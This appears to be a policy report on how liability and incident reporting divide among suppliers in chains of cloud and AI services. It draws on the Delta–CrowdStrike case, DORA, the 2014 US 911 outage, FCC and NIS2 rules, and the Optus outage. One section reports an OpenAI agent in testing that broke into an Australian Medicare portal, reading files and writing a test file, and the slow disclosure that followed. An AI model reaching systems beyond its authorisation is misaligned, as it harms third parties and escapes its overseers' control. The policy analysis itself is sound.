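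Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights because of the CrowdStrike outage. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) puts the airline's losses at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions (Fortune, 2024), which would be less than 2% of the losses Delta claims.

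Delta alleges that CrowdStrike did not test the update on even one computer, sent it to all customers at once instead of in stages, and had no way to reverse it. Delta also says it had turned off automatic updates but received this one anyway. These allegations matter because Georgia law, which the court is applying, defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight care. Delta also described the breach of contract itself as intentional or grossly negligent, presumably so it could attack the cap even if its other claims failed.

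CrowdStrike has two main defences besides the cap. One is Georgia's economic loss rule, under which a company that has lost only money through a broken contract generally has to sue under the contract, not for negligence. The other is that Delta made its own losses worse. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike argues that Delta refused offers of help and recovered much more slowly than other airlines. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five.

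On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass (unauthorised access to its computers). She also allowed a narrower fraud claim about CrowdStrike's promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

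Ellerbe was unimpressed by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She wrote that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule. Transportation Today concludes from this that the cap will probably apply, but the ruling settled only which claims could continue. Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling is weak evidence that Delta will win.

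The parties to the case were still exchanging evidence in the spring of 2026, according to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter that ended on 30 April. CrowdStrike could not estimate its possible loss. It had offered settlements to some other customers. It described the amount as immaterial and expected its insurers to cover all of it.

Insurance may not cover the losses that cloud contracts leave customers to bear. United Airlines' cyber insurer has refused to pay for the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated United in full (*United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, Law360).

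Passengers who sued CrowdStrike directly lost in June 2025, because a federal court in Texas held that a law deregulating airlines overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike (2025)). But a federal judge let some passengers' claims against Delta go ahead and revived others in January 2026, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder (2026)). Delta may therefore have to pay customers for a failure that began at its supplier, while the cap limits what it can recover.

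An AWS customer would struggle to use the gross negligence exception, because the Enactors collided through a rare accident of timing in a system that had backups and a check against old plans, even if the check was poor. The Virginia host's failure in the triage example is closer to Delta's account of CrowdStrike, because one test alert sent through the host's parser after the model changed would have exposed the fault. If the integrator could prove that the host ran no such test, it might recover the €190,000 it had to pay because of the host's cap, depending on which law governed the contract.

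### The EU's rules for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses the same dependence in finance through supervision. A bank that outsources computing remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, so it cannot excuse a failure to its supervisor by blaming AWS. Similarly, Perplexity's users could not be expected to go to AWS themselves.

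DORA also requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include service levels, where the supplier will process data, and help when something goes wrong. For critical or important functions, the bank must have rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. A bank can tell its supplier that the law requires these terms, while the triage integrator has to bargain for them.

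The Act does not ban liability caps or set compensation for outages. A bank with a $10,000 monthly bill could have all these rights and still get only the $2,500 credit.

DORA's other innovation is direct oversight of suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. Banks keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three EU financial supervisory authorities (for banking, markets and insurance) use these to decide which suppliers are critical. They published the first list on 18 November 2025, four weeks after the AWS outage. It named 19 companies:

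- **Cloud and software:** AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP.
- **Financial data and systems:** Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business.
- **IT services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.
- **Networks and data centres:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Equinix and InterXion.

The list did not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but the list covers them as suppliers of technology services to finance, and their designation does not depend on whether they build AI.

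One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with the authority's requests or inspections can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. An outage alone does not trigger these penalties. The recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using a supplier that ignores the risks.

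Suppose a French bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock to screen payments for fraud. The bank answers to its supervisor whether AWS's servers fail or Claude starts giving worse answers. AWS also has an overseer under DORA that can examine an outage, but Anthropic has none unless the authorities have added it to DORA's list of critical providers. The AI Act would cover Anthropic as a model provider, under a different regulator that would look at different issues.

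## The 2014 emergency-call outage in the United States and telecom incident reporting

Phone companies, like banks, share suppliers, and when a supplier fails, people may be unable to call an ambulance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, investigated such a failure in 2014. Just before midnight Pacific time on 9 April, a call-routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped passing on many calls to 911, the emergency number. According to the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), 81 emergency call centres in seven states lost calls for up to six hours, and more than 6,600 calls never arrived. About 11 million people lived in the affected counties. The FCC found no sign that anyone had died, although the lost calls reportedly included a heart attack, an overdose and a break-in.

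### A counter that reached its limit

The Englewood centre belonged to Intrado, a contractor that handled some part of emergency calling for about half of the country's 6,000 call centres. Its software chose which call centre received each call. Many call centres still used an older type of phone line, and the software gave every call on those lines a serial number. Intrado had set a maximum for these numbers. When the counter reached it at 11:54 pm, the software stopped assigning lines. Calls still reached Englewood but then timed out.

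Intrado had a second routing centre in Miami that could have taken over. Calls did not switch to it automatically, because the equipment was still running and the software did not register a serious fault. The software began sending alarms an hour after the failure, but a default setting classed them as low-level. The thousands of alarms were grouped into a summary, and Intrado's staff did not realise what they meant.

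CenturyLink, the phone company that ran Washington State's emergency-call network and had hired Intrado, says it contacted Intrado at 12:58 am. Intrado did not understand the scale of the problem until about 2 am. Both companies then lost more time because they mistook an unrelated CenturyLink fault in Oregon for part of the same outage. Intrado found the cause at about 6 am and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost at once.

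The Virginia host's parser failed in much the same way. In both cases, the system accepted the request, and one step then dropped it without raising a serious alarm.

### Who could see the fault

Most of the companies and call centres that depended on Englewood could not tell what was wrong. Frontier, a local phone company whose customers heard busy signals, learned of the outage at 1:35 am from a county call centre and could not see into CenturyLink's or Intrado's systems. CenturyLink also learned of the outage from a call centre, and could not repair the fault itself.

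The call centres knew even less. They would normally have sent their calls to a neighbouring centre, but in many cases the neighbour depended on Englewood too. Several waited on hold with CenturyLink for half an hour. CenturyLink emailed call centres at about 3 am, but according to one county, many of the addresses were wrong. A lack of calls can seem normal at 2 am, and in northern California, where Verizon had hired Intrado, no call centre noticed the outage until FCC staff contacted them during the investigation.

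Two companies outside Intrado detected the problem. AT&T examined the signals that phone networks exchange to set up calls and saw that emergency calls were timing out after they reached Intrado. TCS, which told Comcast where to send each emergency call, expected the call centre to look up the caller's location soon afterwards. That night there were far fewer lookups than calls, which set off an alarm. TCS and Comcast then sent Comcast's emergency calls to a response centre that TCS ran.

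TCS did not need access to Intrado's servers to do this. The triage integrator could similarly compare the number of patients nurses class as urgent with the number of alerts each host returns.

After the outage, Intrado told the FCC that its contracts prevented it from combining its customers' confidential information into a full account for call centres or the regulator. An emergency phone authority in Boulder, Colorado, replied that if contracts prevented this, regulators should require companies to share the information.

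### Who paid the penalties

The FCC (2015) settled with all three companies that served the affected call centres. It said the amounts reflected how many call centres each company served. The list of call centres in its report makes it possible to check:

| Company | Call centres it served directly | Penalty | Penalty per call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink | 63 | $16 million | About $254,000 |
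| Verizon | 13 | $3.4 million | About $262,000 |
| Intrado | 5 | $1.4 million | $280,000 |

(The settlement order for CenturyLink gives a total of 83 call centres instead of 81.)

Intrado's software caused the failure at all 81 call centres, but Intrado paid only 7% of the $20.8 million, for the five centres in Florida, Pennsylvania and South Carolina that it served directly. For the other 76, the phone companies that had hired Intrado had the duty to deliver calls and to warn the call centres.

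CenturyLink told the press that the cause was "a third-party vendor's equipment failure", according to Next TV's *CenturyLink to Pay Record FCC 911 Outage Fine*. But in the FCC's *In the Matter of CenturyLink, Inc* (2015), the company admitted that it had not warned all the call centres in time, and accepted that it had to comply with the rules whatever its subcontractors had done. In a similar case involving Verizon, a subcontractor failed to notify call centres in Northern California, which missed 62 calls, according to StateScoop's *Verizon fined $3.4 million for Northern California 911 outages*.

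Washington State fined CenturyLink a further $2.85 million. According to AP's *Regulators Fine CenturyLink $2.85 Million for 911 Outage*, the company admitted that it had failed to reroute calls automatically and to manage the system as the law required.

This division of responsibility clearly helps the call centres, which had no contract with Intrado and could hold CenturyLink to account. The FCC also thought CenturyLink was in the best position to judge the risk of relying on Intrado. But the arrangement puts little direct pressure on Intrado, which made the mistake, to avoid another. Its customers could in theory leave, but according to the FCC's report, changing suppliers is so expensive that market forces alone are unlikely to keep the service reliable. Intrado was one of four companies that later paid penalties over outages in September 2020, and its share was $1.75 million, according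 to TechRadar.

The settlement also required CenturyLink to set up round-the-clock contacts with its subcontractors. CenturyLink had 180 days to use its best efforts to get their written agreement to pass on alarms about emergency-call failures, and to get any contract terms removed that stopped it from sharing information with call centres. If a subcontractor refused, CenturyLink had to explain why to the FCC in writing. A similar rule could help the Dutch integrator when a host will not disclose its parser settings, because the regulator would at least learn of the refusal.

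### Rules for shared suppliers

From 2013, the FCC required companies that deliver emergency calls to call centres to take reasonable steps to keep the service reliable. They also had to certify each year what they had done about backup power, separate circuits and monitoring. As emergency calling moved to internet technology, more intermediaries handled calls between the caller and the call centre. Some fell outside the rules, and others did not realise the rules applied to them.

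The FCC's order *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), adopted in June, extends the duties to many of these intermediaries, generally if they serve two or more phone companies. The FCC explains that one failure at such a supplier can cut off dozens or hundreds of call centres, and that neither the FCC nor the state authorities could see what precautions the supplier took. Several companies, including Intrado and CenturyLink's successor Lumen, argued that the change was premature. The FCC answered that waiting would ignore risks that recent outages had already shown.

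According to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026), the new standards mean that suppliers of internet-based services should have automatic rerouting, backup sites in different places and alarm systems that detect disruptions automatically, or other measures that are good enough. The order took effect on 10 August 2026, but the new duties will apply in stages. Suppliers will have 18 months to certify their compliance after the FCC issues a notice, which it had not done as of the guide. They will then file again only after a material change, not every year. The rule was written with the 2014 outage in mind and will therefore apply in full about 14 years after that outage.

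### How US outage reporting works

The June order did not change the outage-reporting rules, which are separate from the reliability rules. eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, the official online text of the reporting rules as of August 2026, covers cable, satellite, wireless, landline and internet phone companies, as well as outside firms that provide networks or services these companies use. A company must report outages on any facilities it owns, operates, leases or "otherwise utilize[s]", so it cannot avoid reporting by outsourcing.

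The general threshold dates from 2004. An outage is reportable if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes:

30,000 users × 30 minutes = 900,000 user-minutes

| Length of outage | Users needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30,000 |
| 1 hour | 15,000 |
| 6 hours | 2,500 |
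| 24 hours | 625 |

An outage that affects a million people for 20 minutes amounts to 20 million user-minutes but does not count, because it is too short.

The number of users affected by an outage is often an estimate. In 2014 the companies' reports added up to about 8.9 million users, based on phone numbers, while the FCC's figure of 11.3 million was the population of the affected areas. For California, the FCC's report gave 30,000 people, but its later settlement with Verizon covered about 750,000, according to Fortune (2015). The outage was reportable under either total, because even the companies' lower one gives more than 3 billion user-minutes over six hours.

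Emergency calls also have their own reporting triggers. If a router that directs 911 calls loses that ability for 30 minutes, the outage must be reported however few people it affects. The rules for some long-distance and local switching equipment instead require at least 90,000 blocked calls, far more than the 6,600 lost in 2014.

Most phone companies must then file three reports. The first is a short notice, due within 120 minutes of discovering the outage, giving the time, place, effects and a contact. An initial report with whatever else the company knows is due within 72 hours of discovery, and a final report within 30 days. The person who signs the final report must swear that it is accurate and be authorised to bind the company. Internet phone companies have more time for the first notice (four hours if emergency calls are affected, otherwise 24) and do not file the 72-hour report.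 According to the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026), companies that file daily updates in a separate disaster system during major disasters do not also have to file ordinary outage reports.

Phone companies must notify call centres separately. In 2014 they had to do this "as soon as possible", but they now have at most 30 minutes from discovering an outage. The notice must include what the company knows about the cause, the area affected, the likely effect on the call centre and the expected repair time. Most companies must send a first update within two hours. All of them must check their contact details for every call centre once a year, which should prevent a repeat of CenturyLink's misdirected emails.

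The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential. State and federal agencies can get access if they need it, but they can publish only figures that combine data from at least four companies and identify none of them. The FCC could describe the 2014 outage in detail partly because the companies waived confidentiality for the facts it used.

All these deadlines start when a company discovers the failure, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time to report. Intrado's software failed at 11:54 pm, but a 30-minute deadline that started when Intrado understood the problem would have expired at about 2:30 am.

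### Europe's 24 hours, 72 hours and one month

The EU's NIS2 directive, its general cybersecurity law, sets similar stages for telecom companies and many other sectors, including cloud services:

| Report | US rules for most phone companies | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120 minutes after discovery | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Second | 72 hours after discovery | 72 hours after becoming aware |
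| Final | 30 days after discovery | One month after the second report |

In the first NIS2 report, an early warning, the company states whether it suspects an attack and whether the incident could affect other countries. In the second, it assesses how serious the incident is, and in the final one it gives the likely root cause and the remedy. The American notice comes much sooner, which suits a network that people use to call for help. NIS2 covers a far wider range of companies and incidents, so a two-hour deadline for all of them would produce many reports with almost no information.

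The European Commission requires cloud providers to report an incident if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if its availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller. The percentage test covers outages at small services that would fall below a threshold measured in user-minutes.

The Commission also treats an incident as significant if it causes considerable damage to a person's health. If the Virginia host counts as a cloud provider that offers services in the EU, it might therefore have to report the triage failure under NIS2, even though it has no role of its own under the AI Act. But it would first have to learn that a patient had been injured, and nobody in the chain has a clear duty to tell it.

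ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, combines national regulators' reports of telecom incidents. It sorts them by root cause (system failure, human error, natural event or malicious act) and records separately whether the failure began at a third party. For 2021 it counted 168 incidents and traced 22% of them to third parties, down from 29% in 2020. The share may have changed since, but these figures give a rough idea of how often telecom companies have to report failures that began elsewhere.

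### The Optus outage in Australia

On 18 September 2025 the Australian phone company Optus upgraded a firewall, and for about 13 hours many emergency calls failed in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Ordinary calls still worked, so Optus's network looked healthy. Customers rang Optus to say they could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number, but staff did not pass the warnings on properly. Australian authorities linked deaths to the outage.

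New Australian rules from 1 November 2025 require phone companies to tell the regulator and the emergency services about outages in real time. Parliament also gave legal powers to a Triple Zero Custodian, a government office that oversees the emergency-call system from the caller to the dispatcher. The custodian, which has no equivalent in the triage chain, can demand information from the companies involved.

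The American and Australian rules both followed failures that the companies' monitoring had missed. The Optus failure was harder to detect because it affected only one kind of call, so it is closer to a failure in which an AI model still answers but its tool calls fail.

### What AI reporting could borrow

The most useful feature of the telecom rules is that companies must report an outage whether or not anyone has been hurt. The 2014 outage apparently killed nobody, but the phone companies still had to report it. The AI Act requires a report, usually within 15 days, only once a system has led to serious harm. If the Virginia host had been dropping alerts for a month before the patient arrived, Article 73 would not have required anyone to report it during that month.

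Staged reports would also suit AI, because a company can often tell that something is wrong long before it knows why. Intrado took six hours to find its fault, and Anthropic took weeks to find its own in 2025. A notice within two hours with only the words "tool calls are failing in Virginia" would have been enough for the integrator to send its requests to Frankfurt.

The FCC also received 12 reports from nine companies about the 2014 outage, including Intrado, the phone companies that relied on it, and AT&T, which was not affected. It could compare their accounts and see where the calls had stopped. In the triage case, under Article 73, the authorities would get a report from the integrator and information from the hospital, the two parties that know least about the parser. A rule like the FCC's for AI would require the host to file its own report.

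Common root-cause categories would make those reports comparable. For hosted models, they could include the model itself, the chat template, the parser, request routing, sampling settings, hardware and the integrator's software. A separate entry could record whether the fault began at a supplier, as in ENISA's statistics. With a few hundred reports, regulators could see whether parsers cause 2% of failures or 40%, which nobody knows at present.

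Warnings to dependent operators are harder to copy. Phone companies know which call centres they serve, but the Virginia host has never heard of the Belgian hospital. It would have to warn the integrator, which would then warn the hospital. If each had 30 minutes to pass on the warning, the hospital would hear within an hour of the host discovering the failure, and its nurses could go back to checking every patient themselves.

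User-minutes do not capture this kind of failure. The FCC's definition of an outage includes a "significant degradation", but only in a user's ability to establish and maintain a connection. The nurse's connection to the triage assistant worked perfectly, so under that definition the fault caused no user-minutes of outage.

Counting every user of the faulty service would help only a little. If 40 hospitals each have 10 nurses using the assistant at any given time, the fault affects 400 people and would take 37.5 hours to reach 900,000 user-minutes.

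After the outage, Intrado adopted a better measure, an alarm based on the percentage of calls that its routing centre completed in each 15-minute period. During the outage, 5,618 of 6,410 attempted calls (88%) failed in Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, so the alarm would have gone off quickly. An AI host could similarly report when the share of faulty answers rises well above its normal level.

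The result depends heavily on which answers the host counts. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests an hour, of which 50 come from the triage assistant and five should page a doctor. If its parser drops all five alerts, the faulty share is:

- 0.05% of the host's answers;
- 10% of the triage assistant's answers;
- 100% of the alerts.

A threshold of 1% across the whole service would miss the fault. Hosts would need to measure each model and each important function separately, with a stricter threshold for medical and emergency uses. The FCC applies the same reasoning in its special trigger for 911 routers. Integrators would need to tell hosts which customers have medical or emergency uses.

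Deciding what counts as faulty is the larger problem. Whether a phone call connected is clear, but somebody has to judge whether an AI answer is wrong, and a company could lower its reported share of faulty answers by judging leniently. It is safer to count faults that a machine can check, such as malformed tool calls or, as Anthropic did in 2025, requests sent to the wrong server.

Missing tool calls need a different method, because the host cannot tell from live traffic which patients should have set off an alert. It could send a test patient with obvious sepsis through each server location every 15 minutes. The model in the triage example misses 5% of urgent cases even on a healthy host, so one missed test is weak evidence of a fault. Three misses in a row would happen by chance once in 8,000 tries (0.05³), if the misses are independent. With 96 tests a day, the host would get a false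 alarm about every 85 days at each location. If a parser dropped every alert, the host would find out within 45 minutes.

A partial fault would take much longer to find. If the parser dropped 5% of alerts, the share of missed tests would rise from 5% to 9.75%. To detect that rise at 5% significance and 80% power, the host would need about 470 tests from before the fault and 470 from after it, or roughly five days of testing each. Patients would be at risk throughout.

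A reporting rule based on the share of faulty answers would therefore also have to require this kind of testing. If the deadline starts only when the host discovers a fault, a host that never tests its parser will never have to report one.

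## The OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal: who must be told, and when

Phone companies must report outages to a regulator and warn the call centres they serve. OpenAI had no comparable duty in June 2026, when one of its AI agents broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of it by email almost three months later.

### From June to November

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the access at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian Eastern time (18 June in the United States).

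OpenAI found its agent's access to the portal in August, when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and the portal, on 10 September.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | At most 54 days |
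| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email until someone at Services Australia saw it | 35.5 hours |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late notice (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September, named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, and set up a local taskforce (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted it had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to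 rebuild trust*).

The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It also announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with legislation expected in 2027.

### Who ran the agent and what it reached

OpenAI trained the model and ran the agent itself, during internal training and evaluation. The model was not public and lacked the usual safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government appears to have said whose servers the agent ran on. OpenAI rents much of its computing from cloud companies, so another company may have hosted the agent, and that company's network records could be used to check OpenAI's account independently.

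Services Australia operated the portal and had no part in OpenAI's test. It had no supplier to ask, whereas the hospital in the triage example can at least question the integrator that sold it the assistant.

OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything or kept its access. Albanese called the direct effects minor. Most of the public detail still comes from the company that caused the breach, and its finding of no evidence depends on the quality of its logs.

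### Why the notice was slow and unclear

The longest delay, up to 54 days, came before OpenAI had noticed anything. No reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened it.

OpenAI chose to wait for the next 29 days. It wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the breach.

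The email then went to a public inbox for security tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. It described a "security vulnerability", so it could easily have been mistaken for a routine report from an outside researcher. Services Australia's specialists confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, the same day. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

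The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this incident was something new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

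### Which Australian duties applied

Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. It has 30 days to assess a suspected breach and must then notify them as soon as practicable, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024). The agent apparently reached no personal information, so the duty did not arise. If the agent had copied patient records, Services Australia would have had to tell the patients. Its 30 days would have started only when it learned of the breach, so OpenAI's 29 days of silence would have delayed the patients' notice too.

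Services Australia has itself been slow to report data breaches. An audit reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that it took 50 days or more to report 117 of its 165 notifiable breaches to the privacy regulator.

The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* includes a duty to report ransomware payments, but nobody demanded or paid a ransom. A separate law on critical infrastructure requires the operator of the affected system to report a cyber incident within 12 or 72 hours, depending on how serious the incident is, but that law probably doesn't cover a statistics portal.

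**Computer misuse.** Australia's Criminal Code bans access to restricted data by anyone who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional, and prosecutors would have to attribute the intent to the company, for instance through its managers or corporate culture. The offence doesn't create a duty to notify anyone. Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

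So OpenAI seems to have had no Australian duty to report the breach, and a host would have had none either.

The planned changes would fill part of this gap by letting the new regulator penalise AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber security incidents. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as decided, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review's third recommendation is only that the government "consider" it. The government has not yet said how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

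The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which causes harm and has not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. The suggested wording covers only the developer, so it would seem to exclude a host, or a firm that builds a dangerous agent on someone else's model.

### What American rules would have required

OpenAI is based in California, which has had a reporting law since January 2026. That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

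The US federal government has only demanded disclosure. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the Trump administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The statement, as Eastland quotes it, threatens unspecified consequences for delay but names no recipient for the disclosures and cites no law.

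| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | "Companies", about "their models" |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State, which is setting up an AI office in its financial regulator | Not stated |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Immediately" |
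| Duty to tell a foreign victim | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Duty on or towards a host | None | None | None stated |

A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

The Medicare breach was probably not reportable under California's SB 53, which covers "critical safety incidents". Most kinds involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads a few program files on a statistics server fits none of these. Even if the breach had been reportable, the report would have gone to a California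 office, which can share reports with other state agencies and the US federal government but has no stated duty to tell Australia.

SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, whereas the EU AI Act exempts most testing before release. To cover the Medicare breach, a rule would need SB 53's scope, a lower threshold for harm, and a duty to tell the victim.

### What companies disclose without being made to

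OpenAI has disclosed more than these laws seem to have required. In late September it reported that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how complete such disclosures are. California alleges in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI kept most of its testing incidents from the public.

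*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on a larger group of companies. It compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with the filings for investors that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires from listed companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Companies reported 33 of these (1.7%), 27 in filings about current events and six in annual or quarterly reports. Half of the 1,901 belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before nor after the incident.

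The 1.7% counts only what companies told investors, so a company that warned the victim, reported to a regulator or published an apology would still count as silent. SEC rules require companies to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and one chatbot failure rarely matters that much to a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. Allmendinger and colleagues treat the gaps as missing disclosure, not as violations of the law.

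The sample also leaves out companies that were not SEC registrants, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet. Because the databases depend largely on news coverage, the 1,901 incidents exclude any that no journalist heard about, as they would have excluded the Medicare breach until September. The share of all incidents that companies report to investors could therefore be even lower.

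The study is better evidence that investor disclosure can't substitute for incident reporting. Filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, which can cost the company money, but behind only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

### How early should a developer speak?

Developers have good reasons to investigate before notifying anyone. Suppose that OpenAI searches two billion runs and one in a million looks like a break-in. If only 5% of those 2,000 cases are real, OpenAI would send 1,900 false alarms by reporting every case immediately. Some would go to agencies that check their inbox once a day, and their staff might soon stop reading them.

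An early announcement can also hurt the victim. If OpenAI had named the portal publicly before Services Australia repaired it, other attackers would have known where to look. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. A company may also fear that an admission made before it knows the facts will be used against it in court.

Most of these objections apply to public announcements. A private notice to the victim and its national cyber security agency can leave out the technique and give only the date, the system affected, what the developer has confirmed and a person to call. The victim could then preserve its own logs, take the system offline if necessary and check whether anyone else had got in. False alarms remain a problem, but the developer could reduce them by sending the notice only once it has confirmed that its agent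 reached something non-public, without waiting to learn why.

OpenAI's email weakens the case for waiting. OpenAI sent it after at least 29 days, but it was still a five-paragraph first notice that offered to provide a briefing and supporting evidence later. OpenAI could probably have sent most of it in August. During those weeks, the weakness remained open to anyone else who found it.

A first notice that proves wrong can still do harm if the victim acts on it. Taking a statistics portal offline for a day does little damage, but shutting down a hospital's triage system could endanger patients, so a notice to a hospital would have to separate what the developer knows from what it suspects. American phone companies already report outages in stages, which leaves room for later corrections.

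A duty to tell the victim works only if the company can identify the victim. OpenAI could do so because its logs showed which website its agent had entered, but the Virginia host in the triage example could not.

Australia's plans could also conflict with each other. A developer that faces prosecution for failing to prevent harm has a reason not to report incidents that only its own logs reveal, and the penalty for late notice can be enforced only if someone else discovers the incident. Parliament could reduce that risk by barring prosecutors from using a company's prompt first notice as evidence against it, while still allowing evidence they find independently.

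## Proposed rules for dividing responsibility, applied to one failure

In the triage example, the court assigned 60% of the patient's €400,000 loss to the Virginia host, whose parser dropped the alert. It assigned 20% each to the integrator, which did not check for missing alerts, and the developer, which did not tell hosts about its new format. The court had to use its judgment because neither the Product Liability Directive nor American tort law has a formula for these percentages. Researchers have proposed several rules that could guide or replace that judgment, and these rules lead to very different results for this patient.

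### The company that controls the failing layer pays

Blycha and colleagues treat an AI system built on somebody else's model as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware up to the records of what the system did. Under their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would record which company holds each layer, and liability for a failure could fall on the company that controls the failed layer. A company that owns the finished product would not be liable for layers it doesn't control.

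This rule suits the triage failure as it happened. The host ran the parser that failed, so the host pays the whole €400,000. The integrator pays nothing for a server it could not inspect, though one could fairly ask why its own software had no check.

A court would need to know who held each layer and which layer failed. The registry would help identify who held each layer, since it could lead the patient's lawyer to a host he had never heard of. It would help less in finding the layer that failed. The architecture also checks and logs each action an AI agent asks to take, but the parser discarded the alert before any other software received a request to act, so the log for that night would probably look normal.

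The rule breaks down when two layers each work as designed but fail together, as Kimi K2's template and vLLM did when vLLM dropped a setting the template needed. If the same thing had happened in Virginia, the developer would have controlled the template and the host would have controlled the server, and a court could not have identified a defective layer. Such failures between layers may be common. According to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for products built on language models, accountability most often fails where a company's own software meets a model bought from a supplier, because the company has no authority over that supplier.

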